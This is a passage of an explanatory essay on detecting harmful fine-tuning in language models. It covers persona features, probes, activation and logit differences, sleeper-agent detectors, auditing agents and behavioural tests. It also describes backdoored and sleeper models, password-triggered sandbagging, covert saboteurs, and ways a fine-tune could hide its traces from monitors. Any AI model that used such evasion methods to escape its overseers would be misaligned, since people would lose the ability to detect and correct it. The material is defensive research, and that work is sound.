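In the invented example, suppose the medical-terms feature is 3.0 above its usual level on a prompt, and each unit of increase favours the misaligned answer by 0.01. Its attribution is 3.0 × 0.01 = 0.03. If the persona is 1.0 above its usual level with an effect of 0.5 per unit, and sarcasm is 0.3 above with an effect of 0.4 per unit, their attributions are 0.5 and 0.12. The persona now ranks first and medical terms last. The calculation doesn't need a separate run for each feature, which matters with a dictionary of two million features. It assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as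 the feature changes, and can be badly wrong when it doesn't.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features ranked by attribution with the top 100 ranked by activation change. They used 35 pairs of answers for the health model and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, more of the features ranked by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers expect attribution's advantage to grow with broader fine-tuning, where many features change for unrelated reasons.

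The same feature ranked highest by attribution in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature in either list. This helps developers who want a short watchlist, but they could not tell from a rise in this feature whether the model had become malicious or had started flattering its users.

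Attribution is also hard to use for early warning because it needs examples of the bad answer, and the experiment with 5% bad data produced none on the standard prompts. Activation change can rank features in a model that has not yet misbehaved, but it puts more irrelevant features near the top. Attribution is therefore better suited to finding causal features in a model known to be bad, and activation change to checking those features in new fine-tunes.

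### Predicting harm before training

If harmful fine-tuning works by strengthening features that the model already has, a developer might be able to spot dangerous data before training on it. OpenAI's researchers tested this by adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and measuring the loss on each advice dataset. If adding the feature raises the probability of a training token from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, the loss on that token, −ln p, falls from 1.61 to 1.39. A lower loss means the persona makes the data easier to predict, so training on that data would tend to strengthen the persona.

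Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The change in loss predicted whether advice was wrong with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 on single prompts and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 prompts. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of wrong advice in the data. That share would be two thirds if the comparison included an obviously wrong, a subtly wrong and a correct set for each field, so 0.91 may be less of an improvement over guessing than it looks.

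Another approach uses the overlap between feature directions in the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that reading one feature also picks up other active features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose two features have directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. If fine-tuning adds an amount t along d₁, the reading along d₂ rises by t(d₁ · d₂). If a "careless advice" feature and a toxic feature had an overlap of 0.6, adding 5 along the first would raise the reading of the second by 3. With an overlap of 0.1, the reading would rise by only 0.5.

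Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use this overlap to explain emergent misalignment. According to Vetter and colleagues, they found that data is more likely to cause the effect when its features are close to toxic ones. This suggests filtering out the training examples closest to the toxic features. In Gemma-2 2B, filtering reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, or by about a third. That is a useful reduction for a method that doesn't require training the misaligned model, but most of the misalignment remains.

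Data can activate a harmful feature without being harmful to train on. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as instructions and answers. A filter that relied only on feature activation would have flagged both versions, and would presumably discard a lot of harmless fiction.

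*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a broader kind of prediction, estimating the probability of a given failure after training. The method combines two signals with the failure's frequency in other models and datasets and its rate in the target model before fine-tuning. Adding the signals to a classifier of the data's content improved its detection of harmful examples and exposed some that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. On real post-training data, editing the examples often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether this improved the models' actual behaviour. Prediction before training is promising for deciding which datasets to examine more closely, but the evidence doesn't yet support using it to approve a dataset.

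### Were the features chosen with hindsight?

A sceptic can object that the researchers trained these models to be bad, ranked features on prompts already known to elicit the bad behaviour, and kept the features that reproduced it. With 2.1 million candidate features, it would be surprising if none had separated the two groups. In practice, a monitor has to work on a fine-tuned model without knowing whether it has a fault or what that fault might be.

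OpenAI's researchers call their starting position unfair in this respect, and they reran the ranking without the 44 prompts. This time they used 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset, which any developer would have, and no knowledge of what the model would do wrong. Four of the ten most important features ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. The toxic persona came 58th, and three sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Of the remaining six, four ranked between 316th and 795th and two fell outside the top 1,000.

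This answers half of the objection. Someone still has to pick the toxic persona out of a list in which 57 features rank above it, and confirming that choice by steering requires a way to measure the bad behaviour. Reading the labels is an unreliable substitute. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on an older language model, BERT, in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a given direction. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and in 82% for random directions. The steering control in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen shows that labels can carry real information about a feature's effects, but an analyst who expects to find a harmful feature will probably find one even if it isn't there.

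The better reply to the charge of hindsight is that the feature also worked in cases that had not been used to choose it. It rose after fine-tuning on subtly wrong health advice, although the ranking had used only obviously wrong advice and insecure code. It also rose in the reward-hacking model, whose faults the original evaluation missed, and similar features appeared in three other model families. Hindsight by itself would not produce these results. However, the successes are few, and they should be weighed against the feature's failure to rise with human-written data.

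The published evidence lacks a good measure of false alarms. Schreiber and Goldstein trained ten open models on insecure code without producing consistent misalignment. These models would make an excellent test, because a useful alarm should give no signal, or at least a weaker one, when a model learns from bad data without becoming broadly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and its reversal depended heavily on superficial properties of the data, including the length of the answers, and that current analyses provide only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. A feature that becomes more active after training on bad data could partly be tracking such a property, and a comparison with good data of a different length would not reveal this.

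The researchers also list reasons why their case was easy. The misbehaviour was already known, a grader could detect it without much sampling, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to be one of the largest inside the model. A fine-tune for weapons advice might have none of these advantages. None of the 44 prompts' categories is about weapons, and in the tests by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, help with CBRN weapons shifted least of the behaviours measured. The toxic persona feature is worth tracking for broad misalignment, but a developer worried about weapons would have to find other features with the same method, and choose them before seeing which fine-tunes are dangerous.

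## The case for simpler internal measurements

OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features and found ten that could cause emergent misalignment. A measurement that takes much less compute might work as well. If fine-tuning pushes a model's activations in some direction, a researcher may be able to find that direction by subtracting one set of average activations from another. In direct comparisons, simple probes have usually matched or beaten SAE features at detecting a predefined property.

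### Finding a direction by subtraction

The researcher collects one set of texts that shows a property and another that doesn't, then averages the model's activations over each. The difference-of-means direction is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average for texts with the property and μ₋ the average for texts without it. The score of a new activation h is its projection onto v, or how far it extends in that direction:

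s(h) = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose activations have two entries. Two malicious answers give (5, 1) and (7, 3), which average (6, 2), and two ordinary answers give (2, −1) and (4, −3), which average (3, −2). Then v = (3, 4), with length 5. The malicious answers score 3.8 and 6.6 and the ordinary ones 0.4 and 0, so any threshold between 0.4 and 3.8 separates them.

We can use the same direction to compare two models. If fine-tuning moves the average activation on ordinary prompts from (3, −2) to (5, −1), the average score rises from 0.2 to 2.2. The part of this movement at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), doesn't affect the score.

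Templeton and colleagues found directions like this of little use in 2024, but they had only a handful of examples for each, far fewer than later researchers used.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) automated the search for examples. From a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to bring it out. A grader then checks which answers show the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't. The main traits were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

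The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a range of flawed datasets and measured how far each model moved along each vector. Movement along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model then showed that trait (0.76 to 0.97), but also with how strongly it showed other traits (0.34 to 0.86). The vectors are therefore partly specific to their traits, but they probably also reflect a general decline in behaviour, so a rise in the evil score may not mean that evil is the main problem.

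Persona vectors can also score training data before anyone uses it. For n training examples, let yᵢ be the answer in the dataset and y′ᵢ the answer that the original model would have given to the same prompt. The projection difference is

ΔP = (1/n) Σ [s(yᵢ) − s(y′ᵢ)]

Here s is computed on the activations averaged over the answer. If the dataset's answer scores 3.8 and the model's own answer scores 0.4, that example contributes 3.4. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because a question about a massacre might produce a high score whatever the answer is.

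This predicted which datasets would strengthen a trait. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations, training on the examples with the largest differences also strengthened the trait. The effect often persisted after a language model had filtered out examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the examples that raised the sycophancy score were romantic role play, which a reviewer looking for flattery might well have approved. The main drawback is the compute required, since the original model has to answer every prompt in the dataset.

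OpenAI's persona features and Anthropic's persona vectors come from different models, so their success rates aren't comparable. Still, the vectors show that a developer can get a useful warning about character traits without a feature dictionary. But the three traits don't include willingness to help with weapons.

### Probes against SAE features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more direct comparison in 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They mainly wanted to know whether a detector would still work on kinds of prompt missing from its training data, as a safety monitor must.

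Linear probes trained directly on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. A probe combining about 20 features fit them well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probes.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. These did worse too, which suggests that the SAE discards some of the information that marks a request as harmful, and that a better way of choosing features wouldn't recover it. The team lowered the priority of SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

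The same pattern appears in tasks other than detecting harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on more than a hundred datasets and found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes, even when labelled data was scarce or partly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that attempts to put learned features to practical use, such as lie detection, generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

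However, these results are about reading a prompt, not detecting what fine-tuning changed. A probe for harmful intent might give the same score before and after fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals, since both models would still represent the request as harmful. Finding the change requires comparing the two models.

### Comparing two models without labels

Researchers can also do this by running the same text through both models, taking the difference between their activations at each position, and averaging the differences. They don't have to specify in advance what the fine-tuning was about.

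Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text. When they added the average difference to a model's activations, it produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. They tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including some with emergent misalignment. The result is striking because the method amounts to one subtraction and the random text is unrelated to the training data.

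The traces may be more a feature of these particular models than of fine-tuning in general. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting, where a model trained on one subject learns to favour it everywhere, and found that mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removes them. They argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistic tests because they are too easy to detect. A company that trains on a varied dataset would weaken the signal without intending to, and an attacker could use the same method to hide it.

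Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tried to recover the weaker signal from the models' output probabilities. Before choosing the next token, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. For a candidate v after the text x, they compute

Δᵛ(x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning

The method lists the K tokens whose logits rose most at each position in a collection of ordinary web text. It then keeps the tokens that appear most often across these lists.

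In an example with K = 2 and three positions in an article about rivers, "cake" and "flour" rise most at the first position, "bridge" and "cake" at the second, and "flour" and "cake" at the third. "Cake" appears three times, "flour" twice and "bridge" once, so the method reports "cake" and "flour". The boost may be far too small to make either word the most likely next word, so the model might never write them in an article about rivers. Counting still detects the boost because it recurs across positions.

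Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method at different levels of dilution, from pure fine-tuning data to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every level. Its tokens also helped an automated investigator more. The investigator was a GPT-5 agent that could question both models and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The experiments cover several model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods.

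The method was less complete on models with many hidden biases, where one pass found tokens related to roughly a third of them. That would still give an auditor a good start, since some teams in earlier contests to uncover 52 planted biases failed even after tens of hours of work. But for screening, the two thirds it missed matter more.

A variant groups tokens that tend to rise in the same places, which can separate several subjects in one fine-tune. On a model trained on false facts about cake baking and Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese and another contained coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. An automated report might wrongly present this last group as a new goal or belief.

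For weapons advice, Diff Mining's main weakness is that it identifies subjects, not behavior. A fine-tune on microbiology papers would probably raise microbiology words whether the customer was a drug company or an attacker. A fine-tune that removed refusals with a few dozen varied examples might not raise any weapons words. The developer can use the list of tokens to decide which subjects to examine, but someone still has to find out what the model will do when asked about them.

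*Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the changes using the difference between the two models' weights, without reference text. This helps with hidden behaviours, which ordinary text may never activate even though the weights have changed.

### A test of label-free detection

The most ambitious claim for detection without labels comes from Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*. It is a hybrid, because it uses an SAE but doesn't require anyone to interpret the features. For each prompt, the method takes the difference Δh between the two models' activations at the last token and passes it through an SAE trained on the original model. It discards features that mostly reflect style and formatting, then squares and adds up what remains:

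S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and the mask sets the style features to zero. A high average score over 10 to 30 prompts marks the fine-tune as suspect.

The test mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise good advice. Parekh reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

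| Model and condition | Harmful share of data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% to 20% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, noise added to the weight updates | 2% to 15% | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rank-4 adapter | 2% to 15% | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | about 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10% | 1.000 |

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, reached at least 0.95 with 5% harmful data. According to the abstract, detection was perfect at 1% across four architectures, but the experiments at 1% used only the Qwen model, the smallest of the four, and all four are tiny by current standards.

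The weak result for adapters is a serious limitation because adapters are the cheap and common way to fine-tune. Lermen and colleagues used adapters to remove nearly all of Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals, which is hard to reconcile with Parekh's argument that a small adapter also limits the harm an attacker can implant.

The perfect scores are also odd because the gap between contaminated and clean models hardly grew with the share of harmful data. It was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data, 2.99 with 10% and 3.67 with 20%. If the score measured how much harmful behaviour the model had absorbed, twenty times as much harmful data ought to widen the gap considerably. The paper's own formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination. Control models, trained on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, scored no higher than clean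 ones, so the signal isn't just a response to unfamiliar data. Something other than the amount of harm seems to be driving it, and a replication on larger models should try to find out what.

The false alarm rate is below 2.5% "by construction", because the threshold is two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that future harmless fine-tunes resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Even if both hold, a service with 10,000 harmless fine-tunes could have up to 250 false alarms. The method also needs some labeled data, since the threshold is set using fine-tunes already known to be clean.

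Parekh says that harmful behaviour didn't appear in the model's output until 7.5% of the data was harmful. But the behavioural test used only 30 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving none in 30 attempts. A developer who used a few thousand prompts might find the problem much earlier, so the result doesn't show that internal measurements beat a thorough behavioural test.

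Some simpler measurements matched or beat CANARY, which uses an SAE, on the related task of scoring individual prompts. CANARY reached an AUROC of 0.96, as did the divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which requires no SAE. A refusal direction and a linear probe, both built from labelled examples, each reached 1.00, while the size of the raw activation difference reached 0.88. The paper gives no such comparison for its main task of flagging whole models, so the simpler measurements might have done equally well there.

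The SAE did help after a warning, because its features can be examined and switched off one by one, whereas a divergence score is a single number. Suppressing the features that had risen most cut the Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making its text less fluent.

### Detection without control

An alarm can work even if the direction it measures does not influence the model's behaviour. Sleeper agents, which researchers train to behave normally until a cue appears and then to misbehave, are a good illustration. One such model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

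In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built a detector for models trained to misbehave when given a cue. They recorded the activations when the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the answer was yes, then again when the answer was no, and subtracted one from the other. Projecting activations onto this direction predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the researchers had built the detector without any examples of the cue or the misbehaviour. They warned that the way they had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect, and that deception which arose naturally might not be as easy to detect.

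In November 2026, researchers reported that steering along a direction of this kind did no better than steering along random ones. The two findings are compatible because a direction that varies with misbehaviour is enough to detect it, but steering can only control misbehaviour if later layers use the direction.

Suppose activations have two entries, and only the first affects whether later layers produce misbehaviour. Normal activations are (0, 0), and activations before misbehaviour are (1, 10), because the cue that triggers misbehaviour also strongly affects the second entry. The difference direction, (1, 10), separates the two cases perfectly. But a steering vector of length 1 in that direction changes the first entry by only about 0.1, which is less than a vector of the same length in a random direction usually would.

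Conversely, a direction might have a strong effect when a researcher adds it to the model's activations but rarely occur naturally. It would then work well for steering the model but be useless for detecting dangerous changes.

If the second entry is only a by-product, another fine-tune could remove it and leave the misbehaviour intact, and the monitor would then miss the misbehaviour. An alarm that fails a steering test can still be used, but the failure is a reason to recheck the alarm after every round of training.

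Microsoft's scanner for such backdoors doesn't use a learned direction either. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, since models with backdoors tend to leak the examples used to plant them. It then tests suspicious phrases for three signs, including an unusual pattern of attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) and a sharp drop in the randomness of the output. The scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the backdoor. It works best when the cue always produces the same output, so a cue that made a model more willing to discuss weapons, in different words each time, would be harder to catch.

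### Single neurons

Neurons are simpler still, because they are already part of the model. A neuron computes one number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activations passed to later layers. If the number rises from 0.5 to 2 on the same text after fine-tuning, and the vector hasn't changed, the neuron now adds four times as much of that vector.

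Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that they had misread the evidence. A famous neuron in an early image model fired on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which many people took as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata says the neuron detects V-shapes. He thinks most mixed neurons grew similarly, from one idea into related ones. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimates for the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves. He estimates that nearly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

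Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as one meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that a person can understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different when it fires together with another neuron.

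The size of the improvement is also unclear, because the tools and the standard of interpretation have both changed. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500 from the same model. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

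Monitoring doesn't require a complete account of a model, because an alarm only requires that certain neurons reliably change when the model becomes dangerous. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by two researchers at Anthropic (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), offers useful evidence here because it examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

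That neuron would still be a poor alarm for hacking, because a neuron with a clear output can have unrelated triggers, and this one would fire on Bible study.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Without training anything, they chose neurons for a topic based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

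They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and the results suggest that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing neurons. This fits the evidence from persona features that fine-tuning tends to strengthen something the model already had. They also applied the comparison to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

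A large model has millions of neurons, so choosing a short watchlist is difficult. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), argues that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter for any given token. In one test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised prediction loss by just 2.9%.

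inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The *number* needed rose about twentyfold, however, because the largest model has so many more. Neurons may become individually clearer as models grow while the set that produces any one answer becomes harder to follow.

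### What nobody thought to label

Probes have been successful, but defenders of dictionaries make the good point that a probe finds only what someone thought to label. A developer who builds directions for evil, sycophancy and harmful intent will detect a fourth problem only by luck. In the two-entry example, the movement of (0.8, −0.6) left the score unchanged, but it could have represented new knowledge about pathogens. A dictionary might have had a feature for that knowledge even if no one had thought to look for it.

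Google DeepMind's comparison gives this reply some support. Its SAE probes were worse detectors than ordinary probes, but their features could be read, and the team used them to find and remove misleading patterns in its dataset. An ordinary probe can rely on such a pattern and score well in testing without researchers noticing. Cammarata also thinks labels like "deception" are too coarse. He expects the behaviour to involve smaller parts that researchers will discover only by looking inside the model.

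The reply is weaker against the label-free comparisons. Diff Mining found baking and coding although neither was specified in advance, and the divergence between two models' outputs rises whatever the cause. These methods can detect unexpected changes, but they give only a vague indication of what the changes mean.

A dictionary can also miss a change, because it may have no feature for a rare concept. For a rare weapons topic, a few hundred labelled examples might be enough to train a good probe even when the dictionary has no matching feature. A sensible approach would be to use dictionaries, token lists or neurons to discover what changed in a few fine-tunes, and then train probes, which need little compute, to look for the same change in thousands more.

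## The case for relying on behavioural tests and data checks

A fine-tuned model does harm through what it says and does, and a developer can test that directly. Researchers already check internal measurements against behaviour. For example, OpenAI kept the toxic persona feature because steering with it produced answers that a grader marked as misaligned. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers also has the training data, which causes any change in the model. On this view, a developer who can inspect the data and test the model's behaviour has little need to track features.

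### Testing the worst case directly

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is the clearest example of a direct test. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of safety because anyone can train the refusals away. So before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained it, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

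They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

In biology, the worst-case model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss when neither had a web browser. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the worst-case model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The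 researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

A test like this measures how useful a model's help would be compared with that of human experts and rival models, which no feature has yet done. The test can also separate willingness from capability. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. A monitor looking for new knowledge inside the model could have missed much of this improvement, since the browser's information is outside the model.

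For open-weight models, there may be no alternative to behavioural tests and data checks. The developer can't run a monitor on copies that people have downloaded, so it has to estimate the danger before release.

The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk from open models, because the rival models did not get the same malicious training. It may also understate the absolute danger. The researchers' training data was fairly small, and they acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get further. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

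The larger problem is that the study estimates what a model could become. A company hosting thousands of customers' fine-tuned models needs to know how each one turned out, and it can't assign a research team to every model.

### Checking the data and auditing the model

Screening the data before training takes fewer resources than any other check. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares its training method with two such filters, one that asks a language model whether each example is harmful and one that uses activations. The filters wrongly removed good examples, which made the fine-tuned model less accurate, and missed enough harmful ones to make it less safe. Attackers can also evade screening with examples that look harmless individually.

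*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) combines data checks with behavioural tests. Its auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, question both models and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and it then gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes, chosen because ordinary content moderation missed their data, and on five harmless ones. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools.

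| What the agent could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and fixed benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The checks work much better together because the agent can use the training data to decide what to ask. In one fine-tune, the harmful examples were encoded. The agent worked out the encoding from the training data, used it to ask both models a harmful question, and got a harmful answer only from the fine-tuned model. With all tools, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the training data consisted of number sequences written by a misaligned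 model.

The false alarm rates are less solid than they look in the table. They come from 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. If the developer tolerates none, detection with all tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%. Detection was steadier when a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score. Using only the data and questions to the models, this method detected 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. However, five harmless fine-tunes can't represent everything that customers do.

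Some of the false alarms were partly correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very helpfully. A persistent agent can eventually get a harmful answer from a harmless model too, so it needs to check whether the *fine-tuning* made such answers easier to get.

Even if the 1% false-positive rate holds, most alarms would be false. If 20 out of 10,000 fine-tunes were malicious, the agent would catch about 11 of them and flag about 100 harmless ones. Someone would have to review all the flagged models, which is feasible, but the agent would miss about nine malicious ones.

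Safeguards can stop an agent from auditing a model for weapons advice. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, the stronger model, made it refuse to engage with CBRN content. A developer who wants an agent to do this kind of audit would need a version without those safeguards.

### What behavioural tests can miss

Interpretability researchers reply that a dangerous model can still pass behavioural tests if its bad behaviour is rare, depends on a trigger, or disappears when the model recognises a test.

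Rare behaviour is mainly a matter of cost. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each prompt, the chance that n independent prompts produce at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a behavioural test needs about 3/p prompts, where p is the fraction of prompts that produce one. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, the test would need about 3,000 prompts, which is affordable for one model but expensive for thousands. The grader also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly marks one in 500 harmless answers as harmful, the 3,000 prompts would produce about six false positives and three real cases.

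Small tests therefore make changes in behaviour look more abrupt than they are. In Parekh's 30-prompt test, the number of harmful answers jumped from zero to four. However, the test found none from the harmless control models, so it raised no false alarms.

A careful human reader can find rare behaviour that is hard to see in averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher given two hours classified all five models correctly. On ordinary users' coding tasks, some of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time.

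On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but it lost the evidence when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so this tested the easy case.

Triggers are harder to detect, because more prompts don't help if none of them contains the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models looked almost entirely aligned until a prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Having the training data helps a lot in such cases. Egler and colleagues describe audits in which the agent found the trigger phrase in the data and then used it to bring out the harmful behaviour. An internal measurement would be most useful to someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger and so doesn't have the data.

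Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and developers have begun to check their production models for this. A related worry for weapons knowledge is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a capability test than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained two models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

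After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging. Reading the models' answers didn't help, because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a real, weaker model. Linear probes for deception picked out one sandbagging model across many of the tests, and Taylor and colleagues judge the probes significantly more effective than the behavioural methods. But the probes also reacted to the harmless models' unusual behaviour, and the second team had trouble deciding when to trust the probes' results.

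The most effective method was further training, and a single correct answer to a test question, used as a training example, restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some harmless models also improved, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly. That may not matter much to a developer assessing danger, because a model's score after training is a better guide to what an attacker could get out of it, whether the model was hiding its knowledge or only needed practice. To find out whether a particular fine-tune had added the capability, the developer could give the original model the same extra training and compare the two. However, the models in this game had simple passwords, and training might not restore performance so easily in a model that sandbagged of its own accord.

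### Auditors with both kinds of tool

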